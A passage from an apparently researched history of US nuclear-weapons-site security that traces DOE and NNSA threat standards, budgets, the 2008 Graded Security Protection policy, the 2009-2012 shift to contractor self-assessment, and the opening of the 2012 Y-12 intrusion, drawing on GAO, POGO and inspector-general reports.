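NNSA's physical security budget rose from around $360 million in fiscal 2001 to $728 million in fiscal 2008, according to GAO. About 60 percent went to guards, so spending on them rose from roughly $215 million to $435 million a year. DOE and NNSA officials attributed much of the increase to fixing weaknesses they had identified after September 11.

Inflation accounts for some of the doubling, because these figures are not adjusted for it. Across DOE, spending on guards and physical security systems rose by almost 60 percent after inflation, to $862 million. The NNSA series also leaves out most security construction, cybersecurity and the transport of nuclear material, so it understates what the new standards cost. The White House assessment gives a higher figure for NNSA in fiscal 2008, $866 million, probably because it counts cybersecurity.

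### The same material under another agency

Some companies store and process Category I material at their own sites, mostly under contract to DOE. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them and sets its own design basis threat. Before 2001 the two agencies had tried to keep their standards comparable. In 2007 GAO reported that the standards had since diverged. It also reported that NRC's licensees, unlike DOE sites, lacked the legal authority to acquire fully automatic weapons and to use deadly force to protect the material.

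POGO's *GAO Report* stated more specifically that two plants making fuel for the Navy prepared for about half as many attackers as DOE's sites did, although together they could hold 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons.

GAO found several reasons for the gap. NRC had helped write the Postulated Threat but did not think it applied to commercial sites. It also limited its standard to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and considered anything larger the government's responsibility. The two agencies had also not fully shared classified information about how terrorists might misuse the material.

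GAO recommended a common standard, but both agencies rejected it. NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, argued in a letter that the sites held different forms and quantities of material, which were not equally attractive to terrorists (NRC 2007). He added that the Defense Department had produced the Postulated Threat and that it did not represent the view of the intelligence agencies as a whole.

Klein's point about the material is reasonable in principle, and DOE had graded its own sites on much the same argument. But it does not justify basing the standard on what private guards can manage, because attackers will not limit their plans to match the defenders. DOE's guards also worked for private companies. DOE could expect them to defend against a larger assumed force partly because the law let them carry heavier weapons, and NRC was already seeking similar powers for its licensees.

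### Were the sites underprotected?

POGO argued that DOE's sites remained underprotected and that DOE was spending heavily to defend too many of them. It obtained a GAO briefing from July 2007 and reported that fewer than half of 11 sites would meet the 2005 standard by the 2008 deadline. POGO estimated that halving the number of sites could save $3 billion.

POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, an earlier report in the same series as its Livermore study, describes a 2004 test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which mock attackers "killed" the whole guard force in 90 seconds. According to POGO, the laboratory had no special response team of its own. GAO had found that one unnamed site lacked its own team and relied on an outside one under an agreement that nobody had fully tested.

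NNSA replied publicly that its sites were among the most heavily fortified places in the world and had met the first standard issued after September 11. It acknowledged that the later standard was much higher and presented the earlier upgrades as a foundation for meeting it. In 2007, DOE told Congress that all its sites could meet the 2003 standard.

These claims are compatible with POGO's, since a site could pass the 2003 standard and fail the 2005 one. But DOE had reopened the 2003 standard because it considered it too weak, so passing it offered limited reassurance. The improvements also did not hold everywhere. GAO reported that in April 2008 DOE's inspectors found significant weaknesses at Livermore, particularly in the guards' ability to protect nuclear material.

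### Building for a standard that keeps changing

Most sites had said they would need two to five years to meet the 2003 standard, but it lasted 17 months, and the 2004 standard lasted 13. According to the White House assessment, NNSA's plan for the 2003 standard was ambitious but realistic after detailed planning and outside review. A contractor that began designing a guard post or vault for the 2004 threat could have learned, before construction started, that DOE now expected a smaller attack.

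Because the government was paying, taxpayers bore much of the financial risk of a wrong guess. The contractor still had to defend its plan to inspectors and compete with other sites for money. In that position, it probably made sense to delay permanent construction and rely on guards and concrete blocks, which are easier to add or remove, though guards have to be paid every year. Consolidation was a safer investment because it was useful whatever number DOE chose, but it depended on other sites and offices that no single contractor controlled.

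Frequent revision also made progress hard to measure. The White House assessment shows that NNSA completed 100 percent of its milestones for the threat policy in 2006. It gives no figure for 2007 and a target of 50 percent for 2010, presumably because NNSA had to restart its count under the 2005 standard.

One DOE site met the 2005 standard on schedule. Most of the others stopped trying in August 2008, when DOE replaced it with a policy that generally assumed a smaller and less capable group of attackers.

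## 2008 to 2011: the Graded Security Protection policy

The Department of Energy (DOE) kept the new policy secret, as it had the design basis threat. The public part of its *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) is a single cover sheet. It shows that DOE approved Order 470.3B on August 12, 2008, that the Office of Health, Safety and Security initiated it, and that it cancelled the design basis threat order of November 29, 2005. The sheet does not explain the change or indicate whether sites now had to prepare for more or fewer attackers. The public learned of the order about two weeks later from an announcement by the watchdog group POGO, *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008).

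### What is known about the contents

GAO gave the most reliable public account of the policy's contents in January 2010, when it reported that the policy assumed generally weaker terrorists than the 2005 standard had but was otherwise "conceptually identical" to earlier versions.

GAO reported in 2014 that the security office had lowered some requirements to reflect updated intelligence about what attackers could do. The office had also taken more account of differences between sites, and had given NNSA and the sites more freedom to design their defences and to evaluate how well those defences performed. Freedom over evaluation is riskier than freedom over design, because it gives contractors more influence over how DOE judges their work.

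DOE had varied the assumed number of attackers from site to site since 2003, so the graded policy of 2008 extended an existing practice.

POGO had published its own description of the policy in August 2008, based on unnamed sources. The sources said that requirements would vary between sites and fall at some of them, which fits what GAO later reported. They also said that Pantex and the office that transports weapons would stay at a level comparable to the demanding 2004 standard, and that a committee of experts would analyse what each site needed. GAO's public reports do not confirm either of these points. POGO's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) added that requirements at some sites might fall even below the 2003 standard, but presented this as the group's own belief.

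### Most sites stop work on the 2005 standard

When most sites stopped work on the 2005 standard, they had no new deadline. GAO found that DOE had set a deadline for each of the earlier standards but not for the Graded Security Protection policy. The policy required sites to keep meeting the 2003 standard while they studied the new requirements and planned how to meet them.

That left most sites working to the 2003 standard, which DOE had replaced in 2004 as too weak. The 2003 standard still imposed real obligations. GAO checked the six sites that expected to keep Category I material for the foreseeable future. One had met the 2005 standard, and the other five had approved security plans for the 2003 standard. Inspectors had tested almost all of these plans, and in most cases the guards performed effectively. One site's guards were rated "needs improvement" in 2008.

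The material was still protected, but the change removed the deadline for improving that protection. A contractor that had not met the 2008 policy by 2011 was therefore not late.

### Livermore: tested between two standards

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was subject to three threat policies in 2008. At the start of the year it was supposed to meet the 2005 standard. But in October 2007 NNSA had decided to remove all of the laboratory's Category I material, which was in a densely populated part of California, and had declared Livermore a "non-enduring" site for such material. DOE agreed on March 7, 2008, so the laboratory then had to meet only the 2003 standard. The money for security upgrades went to packing and shipping the material instead. In August the Graded Security Protection policy replaced the 2005 standard everywhere.

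The exemption was in itself a sensible use of the graded policy. New defences at Livermore would have been useful for only a few years, whereas moving the material would permanently remove the danger there. But the guards still had to be able to defend the material until it was moved.

DOE's independent inspectors arrived in April and gave the laboratory's guard force the lowest possible rating. According to POGO, which cited *Time* magazine, mock attackers stole simulated nuclear material and detonated a simulated improvised nuclear device. The laboratory had an approved plan for the 2003 standard and had validated the plan in a force-on-force test in December 2006. In September 2007 the federal field office had rated the laboratory satisfactory in every area of security.

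GAO later reported that the guards took too long to put on chemical masks, communicated badly and did not go to their assigned fighting positions, and that their commanders could not direct them effectively. The laboratory had not held a full force-on-force test since December 2006, although DOE required one every year.

The defence plan also depended on an armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, which turned out to have numerous technical problems. For safety reasons, guards could not test the gun at the building it protected, and for environmental reasons they could not train with it at the nearby range. The laboratory's quarterly reports still showed 100 percent of the required tests completed on the vehicle and other essential equipment. The tests on the vehicle measured how fast guards could reach the gun and position it, not how well it would work in an attack. The reports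 recorded that tests had taken place but not their results.

Laboratory, field office and DOE officials gave GAO several explanations. A change of operating contractor in October 2007 had distracted staff and delayed the yearly force-on-force test. The "non-enduring" label hurt morale, and experienced employees left. Repeated changes to the threat standard between 2003 and 2005 had also made vulnerability assessments hard to complete. In its own analysis, the laboratory named resource allocation as the most common root cause, but the inspectors thought it had enough money and people.

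The changing standard can explain only part of this, because guards who do not go to their fighting positions are vulnerable to an attack of almost any size. The guards succeeded in four more full-scale exercises that the laboratory held in August and November 2008. More practice probably accounts for much of the improvement. It also raised overtime by 30 percent and left a $5.5 million gap in the fiscal 2009 budget, which NNSA filled.

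For fiscal 2008, the contractor earned $1.3 million, or 9 percent, of the incentive fee available for safe and secure operations, and missed out on roughly $13 million. NNSA cited the failed inspection as one reason.

Even so, the laboratory rated all the inspectors' findings as low or negligible risks. Its officials told GAO that the worst case was unlikely and that the laboratory's security systems overlapped. The first reason would make almost any failure of the defences look minor.

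Livermore also had a history of fixing problems temporarily. Inspectors found its vulnerability assessments deficient in 1999, called them a model for the other weapons sites in 2000, and found them deficient again in 2008.

### How far differences between sites justify grading

The practical case for giving sites more freedom starts with geography. GAO compared the six long-term sites as they stood in 2008.

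| Site | Terrain | Whole site (square miles) | Protected area holding nuclear material (acres) | Unionised guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantex | Fairly flat plateau | 25 | 389 | 533 |
| Y-12 | Hilly, heavily vegetated | 1 | 154 | 509 |
| Los Alamos | Plateau with canyons and mesas | 36 | 45 | 350 |
| Savannah River | Forested hills, swamp and streams | 310 | 16 | 490 |
| Nevada Test Site | Dry lake beds and mountains | 1,350 | 17 | 234 |
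| Idaho National Laboratory | Rolling, arid land | 890 | 9 | 223 |

In Nevada, attackers might have to cross miles of open government land to reach 17 protected acres, and long-range sensors could give the guards plenty of warning. At Y-12 the protected area takes up about a quarter of a small, wooded site, so the guards would probably have much less time. A single rule about fences, sensors and guard posts could easily waste money at one site and be too weak at the other.

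This is a good argument for letting sites choose how to defend themselves, but they could already do much of that under the earlier standards. It is not a reason for a site to prepare for fewer attackers. Danielle Brian, POGO's executive director, asked why sites needed different requirements "if they are guarding the same thing: highly enriched uranium and plutonium."

DOE's best answer is that money should go where an attack would have the worst consequences. Few people would dispute that principle, but there was disagreement about where to rank large stocks of highly enriched uranium. Linton Brooks, the former head of NNSA, had ranked finished weapons above them. Peter Stockton, POGO's senior investigator, took the opposite view in an interview with the trade journalist George Lobsenz. He said attackers could quickly turn highly enriched uranium into an improvised device and set it off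 much more readily than a warhead with sophisticated locks.

The technical details that would settle this are classified. But if DOE was grading by consequences, there was a strong case for putting Y-12 near the top. According to POGO, the site held about 400 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, some of it in a wooden building. A nuclear explosion there would be a catastrophe whether or not it came from a finished warhead. Someone could therefore accept the principle of grading and still reject a lower standard for Y-12.

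### Intelligence or money

Before the policy came out, Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security, gave Congress a reason for the change. He told a House subcommittee on March 12, 2008, that the 2005 standard was "based on intelligence data that is rather dated" and that the threat kept changing. After the policy came out, sources told Lobsenz that it stemmed partly from new analyses that better assessed the threats to particular sites.

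POGO thought money was the real reason. Critics had already nicknamed the 2005 standard the "Dollar-Based Threat", and Stockton said of the new policy, "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules." The timing fits this view, since DOE dropped the 2005 standard a few months before the deadline, which many sites were going to miss.

The two explanations are compatible. Podonsky linked them in March when, according to Lobsenz, he said that the department had to determine whether it really needed to spend so much to bring some sites up to the 2005 standard. Checking the intelligence before spending tens of millions of dollars on guards is reasonable, but officials may check more eagerly when they expect the answer to save money. In 2008, the intelligence had probably changed and officials probably also strongly wanted to find a change, but public evidence cannot show which mattered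 more.

The budget figures also leave unclear whether the policy was simply a spending cut. According to GAO, NNSA's physical security budget peaked in fiscal 2008 and then declined somewhat, with ups and downs from year to year. A spending cut might be expected to produce a larger fall, but the main saving would have come from guards and barriers that sites never had to add, and avoided spending does not appear as a fall in the budget.

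### Checking a secret change

There is a good reason to keep the number of attackers secret, since publishing it would let terrorists work out how many people they need. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a reduction is justified. POGO wrote in 2009 that most information about weakened requirements and failed tests had come out only because concerned insiders released it.

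Even basic facts about security at Y-12 were hard to establish from outside. In August 2008, POGO officials told Lobsenz that DOE had exempted Y-12 even from the weak 2003 standard. In 2009, POGO instead described a waiver from the 2005 standard. The second account seems more likely, since DOE had told Congress in 2007 that all its sites could meet the 2003 standard, and GAO later found approved plans at every long-term site.

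POGO also claimed that the waiver left Y-12 with nearly 300 fewer guards than the government's standards required. No public document confirms that figure. Y-12 had 509 unionised guards in September 2008, so if POGO was right, full compliance would have meant expanding the force by more than half.

Members of Congress and its auditors can see classified material that the public cannot. Yet nine months after the change, the subcommittee responsible for the weapons programme was still asking about it in public. At a hearing on May 13, 2009, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Department of Energy Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2010), its senior Republican, Michael Turner, asked Podonsky, "What drove this change in policy, and what is the status of its implementation?" The chairman, Ellen Tauscher, wanted to know how it would affect spending on security.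 They may have known some of the answers from classified briefings and wanted them on the public record.

DOE could have published more without helping an attacker. GAO's 2010 report disclosed the direction of the change but no numbers. DOE could have done the same in August 2008 and also said whether its own inspectors agreed. Outsiders still could not have judged whether the new number was right, but they would have known that DOE had lowered it and could have asked why.

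### A weaker threat again in 2011

DOE certified Order 470.3B on May 10, 2011, according to the order's cover sheet, presumably to confirm that it was still current. By then, DOE was working on a replacement.

That year DOE and the Defense Department updated the intelligence assessment of threats to US nuclear sites, now called the Nuclear Security Threat Capabilities Assessment. It covers mainly terrorist threats and draws on past attacks and plausible scenarios. According to GAO, the new version described terrorists as less capable than the 2008 policy had assumed. In 2003, by contrast, DOE had chosen a threat below the intelligence assessment.

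This is some evidence for the department's side of the argument. If intelligence after 2008 had pointed to a greater threat, the earlier reduction would look much worse. But the two departments that wrote the assessment also paid to guard nuclear weapons and materials, so a lower threat estimate could save them money. GAO described the update as at least partly an effort to find and remove unnecessary security costs. An assessment that starts with that purpose deserves more scrutiny, even if its conclusions are correct.

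The Office of Health, Safety and Security was meanwhile drafting a revision of the 2008 policy. The draft covered a broader range of non-terrorist threats, but it would have let sites with Category I material prepare for a less demanding terrorist attack. DOE and NNSA security officials were also working with the Defense Department and other agencies on more consistent standards for protecting nuclear assets. In 2007, DOE had resisted GAO's proposal for a common standard with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

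NNSA's headquarters security office began evaluating some sites against the threats in the draft without waiting for DOE to approve it, and looked for security measures that NNSA might be able to cut. This overlapped with a wider effort to reduce costs and federal oversight that had begun in 2009.

### The December 2011 memorandum to Y-12

More than three years after DOE issued the 2008 policy, Y-12 still did not fully comply with it. In December 2011 the head of NNSA's security office told the site in a memorandum to suspend further work towards full compliance. GAO reported two reasons from the memorandum: the expected revision of the policy would probably make the cost of complying unnecessary, and further work would complicate plans to cut Y-12's guard force substantially.

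There is a reasonable case for the decision. Sites had already wasted effort preparing for standards that DOE soon replaced. If officials were confident that the requirement was about to fall, hiring and training guards only to dismiss them a year or two later would have been expensive and unfair. The memorandum at least gave the contractor a clear instruction from the government.

But the instruction relied on a draft that DOE had not issued. Until DOE approved it, the 2008 policy still officially defined the threats Y-12 had to be able to defeat. NNSA could have let the site finish the cheaper or reversible improvements and postponed only the expensive ones. It could also have set a date for resuming the work if the revision did not arrive. GAO mentions no such conditions. It concluded that the memorandum may have encouraged increased risks at Y-12, but that does not establish whether the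 weaker standard contributed to the intrusion seven months later.

Y-12 had made some cuts to its guard force before July 2012, and NNSA was planning more. Officials in NNSA's security office attributed at least some of the cuts to security improvements at the site since 2008. That may well be true, because better barriers and sensors can replace some guards if the equipment works.

After the intrusion, the Office of Health, Safety and Security halted the draft revision that was supposed to justify the suspension and began rewriting it to reflect what had gone wrong, so NNSA never got the version it had expected. The 2008 policy officially remained in force until November 2016, when the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016) replaced it and restored the old name.

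## 2009 to 2012: NNSA's security reform and reliance on contractors' own reports

The December 2011 memorandum to Y-12 came in the third year of a wider reform. From 2009, NNSA and DOE looked for security costs to cut, relaxed rules that they thought slowed the sites' work, and inspected contractors less. By 2011 some field offices had essentially stopped their yearly surveys, and the Office of Health, Safety and Security had suspended its full inspections of NNSA sites. NNSA therefore depended much more on the contractors' reports about themselves.

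### The complaint

The reformers complained that DOE's security rules were too prescriptive and its inspections excessive. According to GAO, they included the Defense Department, some officials and contractors at DOE and NNSA, and outside bodies such as the National Research Council. They argued that the rules and inspections lowered the productivity and quality of the sites' work, and some officials also blamed them for part of the growth in NNSA's security budget.

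The *Mies Executive Summary and Report* (2005), an independent review of NNSA's security, had already made part of this complaint. It listed "an over-reliance on a compliance-based approach to security" among the agency's cultural problems, along with a bias against training and a failure to treat security as integral to the mission. A site can follow every written rule and still be unable to stop an attack, but that is as much a reason to test the defences harder as to drop rules.

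The National Research Council's 2012 study found that trust between NNSA and its laboratories had eroded. The study was about managing scientific work, so it offers less support for relaxing oversight of a production plant such as Y-12.

Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman turned the complaint into a department-wide plan on March 16, 2010. The plan sought "near-term relief from specific low-value burdensome requirements", according to *Safety oversight trimmed at U.S. nuclear labs*, a summary from Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Poneman wanted to cut the number of safety and security directives by at least half. Lobsenz reported in *DOE To Eliminate 'Low-Value' Safety, Security Requirements* that DOE had launched the plan without public comment and that the plan would let contractors "tailor" requirements. Peter Stockton of POGO objected that DOE should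 be strengthening oversight, and cited the mock attack that had defeated Livermore's guards in 2008.

DOE put the Office of Health, Safety and Security, which wrote the security rules and inspected the sites, in charge of the reform. The office was now responsible for cutting back both the rules and the inspections.

### The Kansas City Plant

NNSA already had a model at the Kansas City Plant in Missouri, which makes electronic and other non-nuclear parts for weapons. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014) traces the experiment to April 2006, when the head of NNSA thought that earlier efforts to improve contractors' performance were moving too slowly. The plant's field office and operating contractor then made three main changes:

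- **Rules:** by 2009 they had cut 160 operating requirements to 71, partly by using industry standards in place of DOE's. The plant closed its own fire department and relied on the city's. A joint board of federal and contractor staff screened new directives and rejected 235 out of 370.
- **Oversight:** for lower-risk work, federal staff stopped checking compliance with each rule and instead monitored the contractor's own systems for finding and fixing problems.
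- **Pay:** the contractor's fee depended on results such as delivering products on schedule. Field office officials described this as focusing on "what" the contractor did rather than "how" it met requirements.

A study that the site commissioned in 2008 put the savings at nearly $14 million in fiscal 2007, about 3 percent of the plant's budget. The total included $936,000 from eliminating eight federal oversight jobs. Nobody repeated the analysis in later years.

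The Office of Health, Safety and Security reviewed the experiment in March 2008 and thought the approach could provide enough oversight at lower cost. But the office found that staff shortages had kept the field office from completing a significant share of its planned security reviews in fiscal 2007, the same year it counted the eight lost jobs as a saving. The Office of Health, Safety and Security advised careful analysis before NNSA tried the approach at sites with more complex hazards, or with contractors less able to find their own weaknesses.

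Kansas City was an unusually easy place to try the approach. The plant was in Category IV, the lowest category for nuclear material, and had no nuclear facilities with a hazard rating, while Y-12 had Category I material and 33 such facilities. Kansas City's work resembled ordinary aerospace manufacturing, so industry standards suited it. Its contractor belonged to a single company, Honeywell, which had its own quality systems. Honeywell's predecessors had run the plant since 1949. Groups of companies ran most of the other sites and had no single set of corporate systems to rely on.

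NNSA at first respected some of these limits. In February 2010 it told Sandia and the Nevada site to adopt similar reforms, but only for non-nuclear activities. A year later it issued an oversight policy for all its sites that drew on the Kansas City reforms.

### Looking for savings

In 2009, NNSA began its Zero-Based Security Review, which applied zero-based budgeting to physical security. In this kind of budgeting, managers must justify every expense from scratch instead of starting from last year's total. Contractors had to report their spending in 41 categories instead of 30, and to list the staff, hours, pay rates and equipment for every guard post and patrol. NNSA officials said the new figures made sites' costs much easier to compare.

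In 2011 and 2012, teams of NNSA officials and contractors carried out detailed reviews called "deep dives" at six sites. They looked for security measures that went beyond DOE and NNSA requirements, concentrating on those not directly related to Category I material. The teams often recommended merging or eliminating guard posts and patrols, but in a few cases they recommended buying more equipment. NNSA estimated the potential savings at about $53 million, roughly 7 percent of its physical security budget in 2008, the peak year.

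It is unclear how much of that NNSA saved. Officials told GAO that some savings had begun, but sites did not adopt every recommendation. Contractors and officials at several sites considered some of the posts and patrols critical. Los Alamos received 24 recommendations in January 2012 and rejected 11, five of them partly because they would probably have increased security risks. The laboratory reported saving nearly $700,000 in fiscal 2013, but part of that cost only moved to another NNSA programme, which decided that one of the guard posts on the list was necessary and took over paying for it.

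Joint purchasing was less controversial. NNSA reported saving about $245,000 on 2,900 protective masks and expected to save $279,000 on uniforms, both without requiring any site to give up protection.

Pressure to cut costs led to fewer patrols at Y-12. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that in December 2011 NNSA told the site to plan for less security funding. The guard company ended its nightly interior patrols, reduced its roving patrols and later announced plans to cut 70 jobs. NNSA headquarters justified the reductions mainly by citing changes in the site's footprint and new technology, but Y-12 had a growing backlog of broken security equipment.

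### The Policy Letters

NNSA's working groups also drafted six Policy Letters to replace DOE's security directives. The head of NNSA approved two in July 2010, one on classified information and one on physical protection, and NNSA wrote them into its contracts in place of DOE's rules. The other four remained drafts.

| Subject | DOE's rule | NNSA's 2010 change |
|---|---|---|
| Classified papers and media | Employees may not leave them unattended for long, even in locked security areas | Sites may let employees leave material up to "secret" level out during the workday in locked areas |
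| Intrusion detection in rooms holding classified material | Sensors must cover the room comprehensively, and sites must test them thoroughly and often | Sensors may concentrate on doors and other "credible pathways", with less rigorous testing |
| Removable electronic media | Sites must track certain classified items individually | No individual tracking at "secret" level or below |
| Keys and entry logs | Sites must account for keys, and staff must log in and out of secure areas | No tracking of keys to lower-risk facilities, and some regular staff need not log in |

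Most of these changes concerned classified information and had little to do with stopping an attack on a uranium store. NNSA said they brought its rules closer to those for other federal contractors with access to such information. They also let several sites switch off or remove motion sensors they no longer needed, which reduced testing and may have reduced false alarms.

The best-documented benefit came from letting employees leave classified papers out. A 2009 study at Livermore estimated that the change could prevent up to $48.5 million a year in lost productivity without any "discernible" increase in risk. In 2013 Livermore's contractor estimated the benefit at $16.2 million to $65.2 million, with an average of $36.9 million.

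The range is wide because it was unclear how often employees used the new freedom, and the laboratory had not routinely measured its effect on their work. The estimates also measure the value of employees' time, not money that NNSA could cut from a budget. Even so, a rule that makes thousands of people lock up their papers before lunch probably wastes a lot of time. Sandia kept the old rule anyway because its security infractions had increased somewhat and it did not want to create opportunities for more.

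The Policy Letters' more consequential change was to give contractors greater authority to make security decisions and accept some risks themselves, particularly for activities that NNSA considered less dangerous. The Office of Health, Safety and Security often disputed the need for the changes and worried that they might not provide enough protection.

### Fewer federal inspections

From 2010 to April 2012, the Office of Health, Safety and Security suspended its full inspections of NNSA sites and made narrower assessments instead. Its officials told GAO that this freed staff to help with the reforms and redesign the inspections. At NNSA's request, the office also gave technical advice to Y-12 and other sites, and in August 2010 it reviewed Y-12's guard force on what it called a "site assistance visit".

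Inspectors also issued far fewer formal findings, which oblige NNSA or the contractor to prepare and carry out a plan to correct the problem. They more often recommended "opportunities for improvement", which a site could legally ignore. The DOE Office of Health, Safety and Security (2010) said in its August newsletter that the new approach was already bringing "definitive benefits". Some NNSA officials and contractors agreed, complaining that the old inspections had sometimes led to unnecessary requirements and costs.

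Some NNSA field offices also made fewer inspections of their own and instead sent staff to watch contractors inspect themselves, which they called "shadowing". These offices essentially ended the yearly surveys, although DOE policy still required them. Other offices kept inspecting independently and checked the contractors' data.

People involved called the new approach "hands-off, eyes-on" oversight, meaning that federal officials would watch the contractor's performance but interfere less in how it did the work. Supporters thought this reduced duplication and let officials concentrate on serious risks and known problems. At two sites, officials or contractors found they had more time to look for the root causes of problems instead of checking compliance with rules. These benefits are plausible but depend on accurate information about where the problems are.

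### How a contractor assurance system works

That information came largely from the contractor assurance system, which the contractor used to measure its own performance and report its own problems. DOE and NNSA had required such systems since 2007, and NNSA made them central to its oversight in *NAP-21, Transformational Governance and Oversight*, issued in February 2011. The systems appealed to NNSA partly because its officials could not watch most of the work directly; in 2014 it had only about 1,600 federal employees, against more than 34,000 contractor employees.

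GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) explains what the policy required. Contractors had to assess their own work, learn from accidents and other events, track problems until they fixed them, measure performance and use the results to improve. For security, the information passed from contractor to government roughly as follows:

1. The contractor chose what to measure and inspected its own work. Livermore's contractor used 17 security measures, including the percentage of guards who had qualified with their weapons and the number of self-inspections completed.
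2. It shared the results with the federal field office. Livermore did this every week.
3. The field office decided how far to rely on them. It considered how dangerous the activity was, how well the contractor had performed before, and how "mature" the assurance system was, meaning how far officials could trust it to find and fix problems.
4. Every quarter the field office and contractor reported on the site's security to NNSA headquarters.
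5. Once a year NNSA rated the contractor. The rating helped to determine its fee and whether it received an extension of its contract.

NNSA distinguished between systems-based oversight, in which officials review the contractor's data, and transaction-based oversight, in which they inspect the work themselves. Under the 2011 policy, officials were to keep directly inspecting high-risk activities such as nuclear security rather than rely mainly on contractors' data, no matter how good a contractor's system or past record was.

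But NNSA gave its field offices little help in applying the policy. It issued no detailed guidance on judging whether a system was mature. It also never wrote one chapter of the policy, which contained only a heading and a note that the details would follow. The chapter would have set up a process for identifying essential requirements, and NNSA officials thought this could have helped contractors choose what to measure. At Sandia, the federal official in charge of overseeing security complained that her office had received too little guidance and training on the new approach.

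The link between the contractor's data and its pay was also weak. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013) describes limited checks at one site, where nobody had defined how the assurance system's measures would count towards the yearly rating. A contractor could therefore report better or worse results without knowing whether they would affect its pay.

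Sandia's record on workplace safety shows how much self-assessment can miss. Its managers had completed 240 safety self-assessments since 2006, and only three identified a problem serious enough to require a formal correction plan. Over roughly the same period, outside reviewers found numerous serious and recurring problems. The inspector general blamed a lack of tools and training, so the managers may not have been hiding anything.

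### What Y-12's system left out

In June 2011 NNSA affirmed that Y-12's assurance system fully met its expectations. It also recommended that the contractor do more to use what it learned from monitoring to improve operations.

This approval did not establish that Y-12's system worked. Reviewers had affirmed "a system in place" and by design had not asked "Does it work", according to *NNSA's Vision Line Oversight & Utilization of CAS* (Liddle, 2014), an NNSA official's slides about the programme, written after the intrusion. Yet *Evaluating Contractor Assurance Systems*, NNSA's undated criteria for these reviews, required a system to be "operational and effective". Someone who knew those criteria could easily have taken the approval as evidence that the system worked.

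Y-12's system did not track certain measures of false and nuisance alarms, or of security equipment maintenance, until after July 2012, though these were essential to knowing whether the site could detect an intruder. Guards who hear frequent nuisance alarms come to expect that the next alarm is also nothing, and slow repairs keep cameras out of use. Investigators later found that both problems had contributed to the intrusion.

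GAO's accounts of the repairs differ. In 2014 it reported that the system had either missed the security problems or given them positive ratings. A year later it reported that the contractor had properly recorded its growing repair backlog in the system but had not acted on it. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the system. The contractor could have logged each broken camera for repair without measuring how long repairs took or lowering its security rating as the backlog grew.

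### Favourable reports and a daily list of faults

Since at least 2010, the quarterly reports on Y-12 had shown its security systems and guards performing well. NNSA officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the field office had based these reports on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA used the reports to give Y-12's security high ratings, and senior officials considered the site one of the most innovative and best-performing in the weapons complex.

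The self-assessment, the field office report and the federal rating all depended on the same information from the contractors. Because all three were good, a reader at headquarters might reasonably have counted them as three independent favourable opinions.

Contractor and federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of all degraded security equipment, but neither group worked out whether the faults together left a whole area of the site poorly protected. The contractor also left known security problems out of the quarterly reports. These reports misled headquarters, but federal officials at the site knew about the prolonged equipment failures.

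Federal officials told the inspector general's staff that they had not acted because, under the contractor assurance system, they could no longer intervene. They believed they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm sounded. One official reported being told not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work and to focus on whether they accomplished the mission. Another said a contractor might never repair some equipment because of cost and risk decisions, which would make the compensatory measures permanent.

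NNSA's written policy did not support their belief, since officials were supposed to keep overseeing security directly. The mistake was understandable, though, because NNSA had told them to rely on contractors' systems and given them little guidance on when to step in. The instruction about "how" also closely resembled the language of the Kansas City experiment, where it had applied to fees at a plant with no significant nuclear material. The officials gave this explanation only after the intrusion, so they may have had a motive to blame the policy.

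Compensatory measures made the misunderstanding more dangerous. DOE's 1995 order had set time limits on waivers that relied on such measures, so that someone had to reconsider the waivers, but NNSA's maintenance policy did not specify how quickly contractors must repair critical security equipment. At Pantex, federal officials had to approve each compensatory measure. Y-12 did not follow that process, so a contractor there could leave equipment broken and rely on guards without federal approval.

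### Warnings in the spring of 2012

In March 2012, federal security officials at Y-12 watched the contractor inspect one of its own facilities. They concluded that its method for testing the outdoor motion sensors was too weak to protect the classified material there and violated both DOE and NNSA policy. According to their report, the contractor had decided that more rigorous tests were unnecessary and had used the flexibility in the Policy Letters to approve the easier tests, in effect exempting itself from the government's requirements.

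Other NNSA officials at Y-12 eventually decided that the problem was not a security vulnerability. They may have been right about those sensors, and no public evidence connects the sensors to the July intrusion. But the officials who shadowed the inspection noticed the problem, which shows that shadowing could work. The episode also shows how easily a contractor could read its new authority as permission to decide which rules applied to it.

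The same month, the Office of Health, Safety and Security made a similar criticism in a draft study of DOE and NNSA policies. It warned that the Policy Letters gave contractors overly broad authority over security and did not clearly separate the decisions they could make from those reserved for federal officials. In April the head of NNSA's security office replied that the letters, including drafts NNSA was preparing to issue, made the distinction clearly. The sensor dispute a few weeks earlier suggests that people at Y-12 did not all understand the letters the same way.

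The Office of Health, Safety and Security resumed comprehensive inspections in April, covering fewer topics than before. In May it assessed Y-12's alarm system and found that the equipment was highly likely to detect intruders. NNSA later cited this result in defence of the site, but the assessment covered only the alarm system. The office did not carry out a comprehensive inspection of Y-12 until August, a month after the intrusion.

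## 28 July 2012: how three activists reached the uranium storage building

Before dawn on Saturday, July 28, 2012, Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed cut through the fences around Y-12's uranium storage building, painted slogans on its wall and chipped at the concrete with hammers. Sensors at the fences detected them and set off alarms, but nobody realized the alarms were real until a guard drove up to the building, at least 20 minutes later by most accounts.

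### The activists and their purpose

Rice was an 82-year-old Catholic nun. Walli, 63, and Boertje-Obed, 57, were Army veterans, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in their later appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). Boertje-Obed had the most experience with this kind of protest. Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, an excerpt from journalist Dan Zak's 2016 book, reports that he had been arrested more than 40 times for civil disobedience and had broken into weapons sites five times before.

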